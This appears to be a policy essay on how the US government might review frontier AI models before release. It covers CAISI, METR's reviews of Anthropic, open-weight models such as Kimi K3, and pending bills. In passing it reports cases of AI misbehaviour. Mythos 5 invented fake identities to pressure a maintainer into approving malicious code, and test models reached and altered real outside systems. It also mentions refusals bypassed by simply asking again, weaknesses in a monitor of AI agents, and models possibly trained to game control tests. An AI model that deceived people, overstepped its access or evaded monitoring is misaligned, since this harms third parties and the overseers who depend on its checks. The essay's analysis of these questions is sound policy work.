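Estimates of the cost of an adequate American body are close to the British figure. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts it at about $84 million a year, which Rasser compares to the price of one F-35 fighter jet. The Federation of American Scientists estimates $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set it up, and proposes that the body recruit 80 to 150 technical staff.

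Its plan includes a computer cluster secure enough to withstand attacks by foreign governments. The cluster would be an obvious target for spies because some tests require a model's weights and others use secret information, such as nuclear weapons designs. It could be fairly small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its Llama models.

A secure cluster matters most for open-weight releases. Reviewers would have to retrain a model themselves to learn what others could turn it into, and they can do that properly only with the weights. The federation warns that if the government hosted a model without such a cluster, the risk of theft would be unacceptable.

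In June 2026, the House Science Committee approved a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

### Directors who did not last

More money would not by itself give CAISI stable leadership. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI and had given up his Anthropic shares to join the government.

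His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since run CAISI as well. Many people who can test a frontier model learned how at a company that builds them. If the government turns them away for that reason, it will struggle to fill 30 posts, let alone 150.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that working more closely with the President could bring CAISI more money and influence. Both could happen, but a committee that relied on CAISI's tests would have to worry more about softened findings.

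The administration has renamed the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and some of its work continues in public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of the risks that models pose in chemistry and the first from a partnership with the center.

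### What METR could learn inside Anthropic

The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times in 2026. It usually had more access to the company than outsiders get, so its reviews give some idea of what a skilled government team could learn.

METR (2026) published one of these reviews in May. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate and found, for example, that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

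*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) considered whether the company's models might pursue harmful aims of their own. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

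In its largest project, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research could produce dangerous models sooner than reviewers expect. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

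They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analyzing the test scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones, which nobody could have done from the public report alone. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR calculated from figures in the private version of the same report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),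 METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR still could not settle many questions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that had mattered most, because it might have helped competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the main question.

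Government reviewers could avoid some of these problems. Like CFIUS, they could study a company's secrets without publishing them, and a law could entitle them to see the evidence. METR acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticized the redactions, but an agency with legal powers would have less reason to worry about that. CAISI has no such powers today, so a company can stop cooperating with it as easily as with METR.

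Anthropic widened METR's access in October 2026, while the eleven-week study was still under way. It began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Six people is a fifth of the staff CAISI had in July to cover all developers.

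### What can a reviewer learn in 30 days?

METR's study of Anthropic's research took about 27 weeks of one person's work. An agency would need six or seven people working full time to do as much in the 30 days that the June order allows. A test of hacking ability is easier to define than METR's question and may need less work, but the agency would have to run it for several companies, sometimes at once.

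A month is long enough to find specific flaws. Bot Mutiny reported that the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Showing in a month that there are no serious flaws is much harder. The testers who examined Fable 5 before its release, including Britain's institute, missed the technique that Amazon later found. Britain's institute has a far bigger budget than CAISI, so more money would not guarantee that American reviewers caught the next flaw.

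Broader questions take longer to answer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between February 16 and March 16, but it did not appear until May. METR (2026) later wrote that repeating such company-wide assessments looked "much more promising" for judging misalignment than examining one model at its public release. If so, regular access to the company would be more useful than a longer review before each release.

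Rushed tests of hacking ability can be dangerous too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which its models got into other organizations' real computer systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One outside partner had built all four tests. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 records missed one of the incidents.

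During a test by Britain's institute, Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny, though the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Reviewers therefore need engineers who can build and monitor a secure test environment, as well as people who can interpret the results.

### A secret test of one danger

The June order's test covers only cyber capability, so it would miss a model whose main danger was biological. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, pointed out on the *Lawfare Daily* podcast (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) that the process also ignores how much a model might help defend computer systems. Reviewers who assess only a model's dangers have little basis for deciding whether to delay its release.

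There is a good argument for keeping the test secret. Elham Tabassi, formerly NIST's chief AI adviser, said in the same podcast that once companies have to pass a test, they start training their models for it. They can also test a model privately against a published threshold and submit it only when they know it will pass. NIST has tried to limit this problem in its own work with a platform, announced in July, that grades models on exclusive test data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

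But secrecy makes a bad test harder to detect. The NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that no outside expert can catch mistakes. The government could reduce this risk by letting a few outside specialists with security clearances examine the test, without revealing its contents to developers.

Mistakes are likely because the science is young. Tabassi compared reviewers to people building a ruler while measuring with it. She also worried that when officials announce that a model has passed, the public will hear that it is safe. The problem is worse for loss of control over AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies may have just trained their models to do well on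 the existing tests. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge the evaluators.

### Could the government borrow the skill?

Supporters of a review do not expect CAISI to do everything. Rasser would borrow staff from the NSA and the national laboratories, pay specialists more than normal government salaries, and provide secure computers for classified work. These reviewers could combine test results with intelligence about attackers, which no private evaluator can do on the same scale.

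They would also have results from a developer's earlier models for comparison. This is the best reason to think useful work is possible in 30 days, although the comparisons go out of date quickly when developers release a new model every few months.

The Senate bill of December 2024 required eight agencies to lend at least one person each. Adding that minimum of eight to CAISI's staff of 30 would still leave it with less than half the low end of the federation's target for technical staff. The lending agencies would lose those people for at least a year while facing more AI-assisted attacks themselves.

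Outside evaluators could fill some of the gap, but most depend on developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) reports that safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its eleven-week study, apart from free use of the company's models, but one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague check that person's work. The federally funded research centers that the federation wants to use as assessors are more independent of developers, because their contracts restrict outside work and they don't rely on developers' money.

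### Does a committee pool skill or spread responsibility?

CFIUS provides some evidence for both views. The Director of National Intelligence does the threat analysis, which gives the committee access to knowledge that the Treasury does not have. However, Kilcrease found that CFIUS struggled to assess emerging technologies, even though its members include Defense and Energy, which both run large research programs. CFIUS publishes statistics on how many deals it reviews and how long it takes, so outsiders cannot tell how often its technical judgments were right.

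In June 2026 the government had relevant technical skill but apparently did not use it. Sexton wrote that the officials who heard about Amazon's findings had not been involved in earlier safety evaluations. CAISI later considered even Fable 5's original safeguards extremely strong. A committee that required testers to report before any restriction might have used that skill, though a single agency could adopt the same rule.

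A committee would be worse than a single agency if its members all relied on one test. If seven departments approved a model because CAISI had found no danger, the decision would look like seven independent judgments but depend only on CAISI's. If the model later turned out to be dangerous, each department could blame the others.

The committee could reduce this problem by making one agency responsible for assessing each risk. The NSA might sign a written finding on hacking, and the Energy Department one on nuclear weapons. Each finding would state what the agency's experts had tested, what they had not had time to test, and how confident they were. The other members could then debate whether to accept the risk without claiming to have measured it themselves.

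## Would reviewing weight releases hold back open research?

The White House's August 2026 framework exempts open-weight models, so no American developer has yet had to wait for a federal review before publishing weights. Critics say the exemption leaves out the only kind of release that nobody can reverse. Defenders say a review would burden the researchers and small companies that depend on open models, while criminals could still download Chinese ones.

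### The case for reviewing weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model or stop people from removing the safeguards. Sometimes people can bypass the safeguards without removing them. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro had refused a few of the institute's hacking tasks, but that testers got past the refusals by asking again.

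Andrew Yoon, research director at the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered (MacCarthy 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). A review would have to determine whether the instructions would have worked, which MacCarthy does not say.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, has a better example in Meta. During a security test, an outside testing firm's mistake let Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exemption, officials might review 1.1, which Meta could switch off, but not 1.2, which Meta couldn't switch off once its weights were public.

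Defenders also need time to repair their systems. AISI has always found closed models to be the best at hacking, and in mid-2026 the leading open models trailed them by four to seven months. Organizations with early access to closed models can use those months to make repairs. If an American developer published weights as capable as the best closed models, they would lose this head start. This is a strong argument for reviewing models near the frontier, but it doesn't justify reviewing the thousands of weaker ones.

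### The case against

Researchers studying why a model behaves as it does often need its weights, because hosted access mostly shows them its answers. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, collected examples for a 2024 report on open weights. In one, from NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, researchers used the weights of Mistral 7B, a small French model, to cut by a factor of ten the computing power needed to adapt it to new tasks. Britain's institute says that some of its own safety research needs model weights. A rule that kept weights private could therefore slow the study of the dangers it was supposed to reduce.

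Small companies use open models largely because they are cheap. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. A company that runs an open model itself can also keep its data private, without worrying that the developer will withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June.

Open models also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use a closed American model to help analyze the attack, but the model's safeguards misclassified the request as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own computers, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

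A review would cost a university lab relatively more than it would cost OpenAI, which already has lawyers and security testers on staff. The computing for some tests is cheap. At the institute's estimate of $46 a run, ten attempts by GLM-5.2 to break into a simulated corporate network would cost about $460. Paying people who can design such tests and interpret the results costs much more. The government could take over that work, though CAISI's small staff would struggle to do it for many developers.

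Unclear rules could harm open research more than the filings themselves. A researcher who cannot tell whether a model needs clearance may decide not to publish it. Because nobody outside the lab will know about that decision, the harm is easy to exaggerate or dismiss.

### What Commerce advised in 2024

NTIA weighed these arguments for the Biden administration in July 2024. In its *Recommendations*, it concluded that the government should monitor open models but not restrict them yet. The agency found too little evidence about their "marginal risks", meaning the harm they add to what people could do without them. It advised the government to collect that evidence, set a threshold for each risk, and consider acting when a model crossed one. Possible actions included requiring licenses or banning the publication of certain weights.

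The agency also wanted officials to track what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. A restriction works best during that period, because nobody can withdraw an ability once an open model has it.

The lag between closed and open models has probably shortened. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Britain's institute measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability for open models released from January to September 2025. That gap later narrowed to 4 to 7 months. The 2024 estimate isn't directly comparable because it covered other abilities.

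The abilities that open models would gain by catching up with closed ones have also become more dangerous. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. The institute did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

NTIA's report, which people often remember as a defense of openness, also recommended that the government decide which models should undergo testing before their developers publish the weights. That went further than the Trump administration's framework. The government has since tested several open models, but it has not published the risk thresholds that NTIA thought should come before any restriction.

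### Kimi K3

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that did better than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tests. Moonshot offered only hosted access at first, then published the weights on July 27.

American and British government testers reported on Kimi K3's hacking ability on July 23, four days before anyone could download the model. According to CAISI, it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best earlier open model, GLM-5.2, scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. On a simulated corporate network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, although it finished the whole attack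 once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, so those scores overstate what an ordinary customer could get. Kimi K3's score is closer to what any user would get.

White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers and had used banned Nvidia chips. Moonshot denied copying other models. AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had probably come out too late to make a difference to Kimi K3. His doubt seems reasonable, because Fable 5 was available for only three days in June and returned on July 1, about two weeks before Kimi K3 appeared.

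Officials discussed several ways to restrict Chinese models, including emergency powers and a ban on government use. The press reported that a general ban was possible, but the White House called those reports baseless. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had neither banned these models nor put their developers on its trade blacklist over copying.

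### Two letters and a reply

On July 24, twenty-five companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). They argued that open models spread the benefits of AI, increase competition and let many people look for flaws. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". By August 2, OpenAI had joined and the letter had 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

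Nearly 200 start-ups wrote separately to President Trump and other officials through a new group, the Little Tech Association, to defend access to Chinese models and ask for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* quoted founder Suhail Doshi, who said a ban would mean "hundreds of companies that instantly die". That is a lobbyist's estimate, but the price difference makes his worry understandable.

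Anthropic replied on July 27 that it had never asked for a ban on open weights. It called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and wanted testing before release to be mandatory for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

All these companies had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, the start-ups want cheap AI, and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones. They disagreed less than the publicity suggested. The first letter opposed prohibiting open weights and welcomed "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation". It did not specify whether testing should be compulsory or whether a developer should have to wait for the results.

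Nvidia and its cosigners disagreed with Anthropic about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. Nvidia's group pointed to the history of open-source software, in which many people find and repair flaws. Anthropic replied that in biology an attacker might work quickly with widely available materials, while defenders would need years to produce and distribute a vaccine. Both arguments are plausible, because software companies can often issue a fix within days. If both are right, the case for reviewing open weights is stronger for biological dangers than for hacking, yet the testing under the June 2026 order covers only hacking.

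### Exempt, but for how long?

The framework exempts open-source developers, but *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their discussions of it. In a September letter to President Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other groups warned that showing the rules only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

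The complaint may make sense even though the excluded developers don't have to submit anything, because the exemption may not last. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that people familiar with the framework said open models might need review later if their abilities jumped. A developer that doesn't know what kind of jump would end the exemption can spend many months on a model without knowing whether it will be free to release it.

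Officials could fix this by publishing the conditions under which open models would lose their exemption.

### Does a US review matter if foreign weights stay online?

Even if the government reviewed every American open-weight model and blocked the dangerous ones, people could still download Kimi K3 and its successors. NTIA acknowledged in 2024 that the risks would persist if other countries did not adopt similar restrictions, and warned that investment and talent might move to places with looser rules.

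MacCarthy replies that a ban could apply to the American companies that distribute and run foreign models, such as Hugging Face and the large cloud providers. This could partly work for a model as large as Kimi K3, because most users would have to rent the hardware to run it. Even at half a byte per weight, the model would fill 1.4 terabytes, the memory of about 18 Nvidia H100 chips. But a cloud company can't easily see what its customers are running, and a foreign government or a rich criminal group can find chips elsewhere. Other developers may also use a large model's answers to train smaller ones that need far less hardware.

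Such a ban would mainly affect law-abiding Americans, who are unlikely to use a model for cyberattacks. It makes more sense against models that may harm their own users. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that the security company CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request touched on politically sensitive topics in China. The article suggests using the powers over foreign technology with which the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. Those powers fit imported models fairly well but would not help with American weights.

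Restricting American hosts would also affect other countries. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep open models as a backup, but they found that this backup is more politically exposed than people commonly assume.

A review of American weights would still be useful in one case, when an American developer wanted to publish a model clearly more dangerous than any already available. A Chinese rival might match it some months later, but defenders would have had those months to prepare. Few releases would qualify today because the most capable American models have so far been closed. Reviewing only those few would hold back little open research, but it would also prevent little harm until an American open-weight developer caught up with the closed models.

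China would have to cooperate for the controls to cover every dangerous open model. Anthropic and MacCarthy both think limited cooperation is possible, particularly on biological weapons, because China would be in danger too. MacCarthy adds that the U.S. government would have more to bargain with if it required all models to pass its tests before entering the American market.

### What cryptographers went through

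American researchers have faced security review of their publications before. In the 1970s, university scientists began publishing work on cryptography, a field in which the NSA had faced little outside competition. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them. One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. The government had put one of his inventions under a secrecy order in 1978, then lifted the order after protests.

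Academic cryptography kept growing through the 1980s, so the voluntary review did not destroy the field. It may still have discouraged some work, but nobody can count the papers that researchers decided not to write. The comparison with AI is imperfect because an expert can judge a paper by reading it, while reviewers of a model have to run it and try to elicit harmful behavior.

Export controls on encryption, which led to the free-speech cases that opponents of AI controls now cite, were compulsory and did more obvious harm. In the 1990s, American companies often had to weaken the encryption in software they sold abroad, while some foreign competitors offered stronger products. The government relaxed most of the rules in 2000, but many websites still supported the weak encryption in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit it.

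That history is a good warning about controls that don't account for foreign competition or that outlast their purpose. But encryption mainly protects people, so weakening it made almost everyone less safe. Keeping a model's weights private might instead protect the public if the model could help someone make a pathogen.

### What CFIUS did to start-ups

*Shielding or Stifling* (2025) examined deals that CFIUS blocked between 2008 and 2017, comparing changes in affected industries with changes elsewhere over the same period (a method called difference-in-differences). After news of the first blocked deal in an industry, start-ups there produced 18.26 percent fewer patented innovations, and the effect lasted about three years.

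The finding suggests that one dramatic block can discourage companies whose own deals were never in danger. A ban on one open-weight release might likewise frighten other developers. But the effect would probably differ in size, because people who publish weights for free may care little about patents or about selling their company to a foreign buyer, and a routine review is much less alarming than a block.

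The 2018 CFIUS reform would be a closer parallel to a new AI review, but its effect on start-up funding is hard to isolate. *National Security Policies and Corporate Investment* studied blocked deals instead, partly because the reform took effect around the time of the Covid-19 pandemic, which disrupted investment.

*Selective Scrutiny* used data on technology deals from 2013 to 2023 and found that Chinese companies bought far fewer American technology firms after the reform, while buyers from allied countries were largely unaffected. Growing tension between the United States and China may explain part of the drop. Even so, the result is mildly encouraging for supporters of an AI review, because it suggests that a rule aimed at a clear group need not deter everyone else.

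The rules of a review can remain unclear long after it becomes law. In October 2019, more than a year after Congress passed the CFIUS reform, the venture capital industry's lobby named 11 areas of the law that needed clarification or changes, according to Axios' *Venture capital industry wants more clarity on foreign investment rules* (2019). Open-source developers have less information than those investors did, because they cannot read the AI framework.

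### Ways to spare ordinary research

A review could apply only to models above a threshold. Size is a poor measure. NTIA showed that Meta's Llama 3 8B did better on several tests than the older Llama 2 70B, which has almost nine times as many weights. Some models for biological design are smaller still. A threshold based on test scores would be fairer, and it should rise as open models improve. Anyone can now download Kimi K3, so stopping an American model that scored 30 percent on ExploitBench would protect hardly anyone.

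A rising threshold is awkward because each Chinese release would in effect set how capable an American open model could be without review. A fixed threshold would be worse, because reviewers would spend time on models that added nothing to the danger. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models by July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. If one in a thousand needed a filing, reviewers would have about 200 cases, nearly as many as the 207 full notices CFIUS received in 2025.

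An exemption should depend on what the model can do, not on whether a university released it, because attackers can use a professor's weights as easily as a company's. For models above the threshold, officials could let approved researchers study the weights without publishing them. This would preserve some research, but leaks are likely. Meta gave the first Llama model only to approved users in 2023, and someone posted the weights online about a week later.

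Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 was an unplanned trial of staged release, in which a developer offers hosted access first and publishes the weights later if no serious problem appears. Moonshot waited 11 days before publishing the weights, and government testers needed only seven days to publish useful results. But the testers had no power to delay the weights, Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and they couldn't properly check how others might change the model by retraining it. A small developer might not be able to afford to host a large model before releasing its weights, so the government would have to offer computing power or accept the weights directly.

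Clearance could also come in tiers, as in the 2024 Senate framework, which would have allowed open publication only for low-risk models. Özcan and colleagues also propose tiers, and would have developers open a model only if they have credible evidence that they can control its risks. NTIA instead put the burden on the government, which would need significant evidence of danger before restricting anything. For a university that cannot afford months of testing, whether the developer or the government must produce the evidence matters more than the number of tiers.

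A review could set a threshold below which researchers could publish without filing anything, and officials would have to show a danger before they intervened. Developers of models above the threshold would have to wait for a decision. Few universities can afford to train a model near the frontier, so most of the developers who had to wait would be large companies. The main exception would be a small lab that retrained someone else's powerful model and made it more dangerous, and it should also have to get approval before releasing the model.

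## Would a single regulator or accredited evaluators do better than a committee?

Lawmakers who want the government to review frontier models have mostly stopped proposing committees. The three leading bills before Congress in December 2026 would let the Commerce Department block a dangerous model, and two of them would leave the testing to private organizations. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have their own plans. A single decision-maker can't deadlock as CFIUS did over U.S. Steel, but it may lack secret information that a committee would have, or ignore problems its decisions cause for other departments.

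### Licensed private testers

The FRONTIER Act began in June 2026 as part of a nearly 300-page discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They introduced it as a separate bill in July. Trahan has since revised it. Obernolte has not signed on to the new version, but Hashim and colleagues report that the two are still talking.

Under the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A developer's duties would depend on its size over the previous three years:

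- Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a model's capabilities, intended uses and risks when it released the model or changed it substantially, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would also have to publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it was following the plan.
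- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would face assessments by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a license from a new Under Secretary of Commerce.

The IVO would judge whether the developer was keeping catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Such a risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it.

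A private tester such as an independent verification organization (IVO) may be able to estimate how much a model would help someone make a virus, but it has no special ability to decide how much risk to life a better research assistant justifies. CFIUS, by contrast, leaves the hardest judgments to an elected President.

The rules for losing a license are better. If a model that an IVO had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, the Under Secretary would have to revoke the IVO's license. The IVO could keep it only by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. An IVO with a rich client would therefore have a strong reason to report problems. It might also recommend every fix it could think of to protect itself, but that is a smaller problem than leaving risks unreported.

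Changes to a released model could also trigger new duties. The July text's examples of a substantial modification include adding a feature or releasing the weights, if the change calls for a new risk assessment. So a developer that gave its model new tools might have to publish another report, even without further training.

According to Sexton, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But the bill never requires anyone to decide before a release whether to block it, so it does not create a clearance process. Trahan's revised version keeps the IVOs and the government's power to block, and sets no binding federal safety standards.

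The July version of the bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. None of the three leading bills would now override stronger state laws, so a developer that satisfied the federal regulator might still have to meet California's requirements.

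### Approval before release, and evaluators inside the company

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. IVOs would again do the testing. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

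Formalizing the practice would have some value. OpenAI waited for a "green light" that, according to the White House, it did not need. A developer that needs a license at least knows whom to ask and can challenge a refusal. But a license requirement would remove the main protection that companies have under CFIUS, where a deal is lawful unless the government acts against it.

The SAFE AI Act would send government evaluators into the companies to test models against government standards before developers released them or used them internally. The Secretary of Commerce could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The bill's sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, making it the only one of the three bills with support from both parties.

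Testing before internal use would cover models like the prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and that helped attack Hugging Face. The draft would also let CAISI make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep meaningful human oversight, which neither a committee nor any other body could do through release review. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

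Staffing would be difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. If CAISI had placed all 30 of the people it employed in July inside those labs, each lab would have had about six evaluators, and CAISI would have had no staff left in Washington. Evaluators who spend years in one company may also come to share its views.

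The draft's timing is another problem. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors promised due process and called the emergency power "targeted". But for the first year and a half, the Secretary would have that power without the tests that are supposed to inform it.

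All three bills would give the decision to the Commerce Department, whose secretary took Anthropic's models offline in June. The secretary would have a firmer legal basis for acting and usually better evidence, but one political appointee could still make the decision.

### Bills with half of a review

Rasser treats testing models and acting on the results as separate problems, and wants Congress to solve both. Some bills concentrate on one.

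Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would put the Energy Department in charge of testing. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is meant to give lawmakers "empirical data, lessons, and insights" before they write permanent rules. The tests would include attempts to break a model's safeguards, and some would be classified, according to a summary by the security company ObjectSecurity. A developer that released a covered model without meeting its obligations under the program would pay at least $1 million a day.

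On that description, a developer would have to take part in the tests but would not have to pass them. The bill also calls for a recommendation to Congress within 360 days on permanent oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that the options even include nationalization as a way to manage superintelligence. Testing before deciding on permanent oversight is sensible if the science is as young as its practitioners say. The risk is that Congress takes years to act on the recommendation.

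The AI Kill Switch Act, which House members unveiled in July after the attack on Hugging Face, has the opposite emphasis. It would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). That power is useful in an emergency, but officials still need a trustworthy way to tell whether there is one. Rasser warns that authority without a credible evaluator leads to remedies that aren't based on validated findings. The June order illustrates this danger.

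Other lawmakers would combine a power to act with much broader regulation. A Senate draft in September would have given AI companies a duty of care to the public, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The head of such a department could argue with the Defense or Treasury secretary as an equal, which the head of an office inside Commerce can't, but the President could still fire the secretary at will.

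### An agency with a ladder of remedies

Rasser's proposed agency, which would run the 30-day and 72-hour reviews, would build on CAISI but have its own statute and protected funding. Its response would depend on what it found:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow way around the safeguards | A fix, then monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who would misuse the model | Conditions on release, narrower access, more detailed logs |
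| A highly dangerous capability behind safeguards that users can get past | Temporary restrictions until the developer reduces the risk |
| An acute threat to national security | Emergency order, classified review, and involvement of other departments |

For hosted models, the ladder would give officials choices that Lutnick either lacked or did not use in June. It would not have settled the argument, because Anthropic thought Amazon's technique belonged at the bottom of such a ladder and Lutnick acted as if it belonged at the top. The rule that goes with the ladder would have helped. It puts the burden of proof on the government, prevents any restriction from lasting without independent validation and a written finding, and allows a court to review the result.

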